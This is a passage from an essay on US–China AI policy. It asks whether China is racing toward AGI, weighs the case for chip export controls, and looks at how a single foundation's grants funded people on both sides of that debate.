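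The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* partly blames the safety movement. It argues that philanthropic interest in existential risk strengthened the government's ties with the industry, because most of the resulting safety work was voluntary and led by companies. One of its examples is Scale AI, which helped the American AI Safety Institute evaluate models. On this view, the foundation could have helped the companies that promote the race without endorsing it.

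### Whether Beijing is racing for AGI

Liu and her co-authors think that the race to AGI is largely an American projection. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading the technology through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 mentions general AI only to say that China will explore its "development paths". Beijing has also not centralized the country's computing power, as a state AGI project would need it to. China's economic planning agency compares AI to steam engines and electricity, technologies that many countries can benefit from at once.

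Spending supports the same conclusion. Zhipu, one of China's leading developers, raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market flotation, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Andrew Yao, who takes part in the International Dialogues, is among those who believe that true AGI will need a body to act in the physical world.

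Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reach a similar but more careful conclusion, that China "does not yet appear bent on racing". They worry that American behaviour could change that. They see three dangers in such a race: the United States might lose it, it might start a war, and either country might lose control of the AI it builds. An adviser who fears only an American loss will want to go faster, which makes losing control of the AI more likely.

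The strongest evidence that China is competing to build AGI comes from its companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. Alibaba's chief executive called it the company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). American AGI projects are also private, so China's lack of a state programme does not mean that nobody there is competing. William Hannas's team at CSET also believes China is pursuing AGI aggressively.

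The cause of the low spending is also unclear. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Liu that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. A supporter of the controls could answer that this shows the policy is working. If the shortage of chips explains China's restraint, selling it more chips might end the restraint, so the evidence against a race would support the controls. But the restraint may instead come from Beijing's own priorities, in which case the controls are holding back a competitor that had not entered the race. Public plans cannot settle which is true, because officials wrote the recent ones after the controls had begun.

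The United States and China would be rivals even without any talk of AGI. They disagree about Taiwan, and Xi has said that China must occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism is limited to the idea of a race towards decisive strategic advantage, which he calls a dangerous fiction that could become self-fulfilling. Founders Pledge cites a Cold War precedent, in which the Soviet Union kept up a huge biological weapons programme because it did not believe that the Americans had ended theirs.

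### One funder behind both positions

The most generous explanation is that the foundation was hedging. Luke Muehlhauser had written in 2020 that he often could not tell whether a policy would help or harm, and someone that uncertain might support several approaches. For a funder that cares about expected value, though, this makes sense only if the grants do not cancel each other out. Suppose the chip controls have a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm, for an expected value of 6 minus 4, or 2. A grant that undid the controls would reduce that to zero, so the foundation should choose a side. But a dialogue that reassured Beijing might halve the harm in the bad case without reducing the good in the other, which would raise the expected value to 6 minus 2, or 4.

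Dialogue could work as insurance of this kind, and so could the chip-tracking technology that CNAS studied, which might one day let rival states verify an agreement. But none of the grant announcements describes such a plan, and chance may explain as much as strategy. Coefficient Giving made 226 grants for AI safety in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, and a portfolio that large will contain disagreements whether or not anyone intends them.

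Another explanation is that grantees are free to think for themselves. Sheehan warned in Transformer that American policymakers had an increasingly unrealistic picture of China. Open Philanthropy renewed his funding in April 2025, the month before the Institute for Security and Technology announced its grant for chip enforcement. Transformer published an article that listed its own main funder among the promoters of the race to AGI. A foundation steering its grantees towards hawkishness would have dropped both Sheehan and Transformer.

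Their independence has limits. Holden Karnofsky, who had overseen the foundation's grants, left it to become a visiting scholar at Carnegie, one of its grantees. He explained in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that his work no longer involved much grantmaking. In 2025 he joined Anthropic, which lobbies for chip controls. According to Carnegie, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI regulation, holds posts there and at GovAI. Two of the experts Liu relied on, Sheehan and Kyle Chan, had worked at institutions the foundation had funded. Critics of the race may therefore seem more numerous than they are, as supporters of chip controls did.

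Much of that criticism was made without the foundation's help. Paul Triolo works at a consultancy. Späth (2026) attacked the race framing in *The Great AI Game*, a paper produced with Austria's defence ministry, and a project at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy published *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays on the same theme. The two camps also overlap. Hashim, who co-wrote the paper against the race story, had also criticised Trump for letting Nvidia sell the H20 to China. He evidently thinks a government can withhold chips without believing in a race to AGI.

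The foundation's critics have a stronger case when they compare the influence of its grants. Its grants to CSET supported people who went on to design the October 2022 rule, whereas Sheehan's first grant came in March 2022, after Biden had approved the plan. The International Dialogues began a year after the rule took effect. Horizon fellows have worked for the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, but the foundation never built a comparable route into government for specialists in cooperation with China. Demand for such specialists was also low. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists in 2026 and called for international cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.
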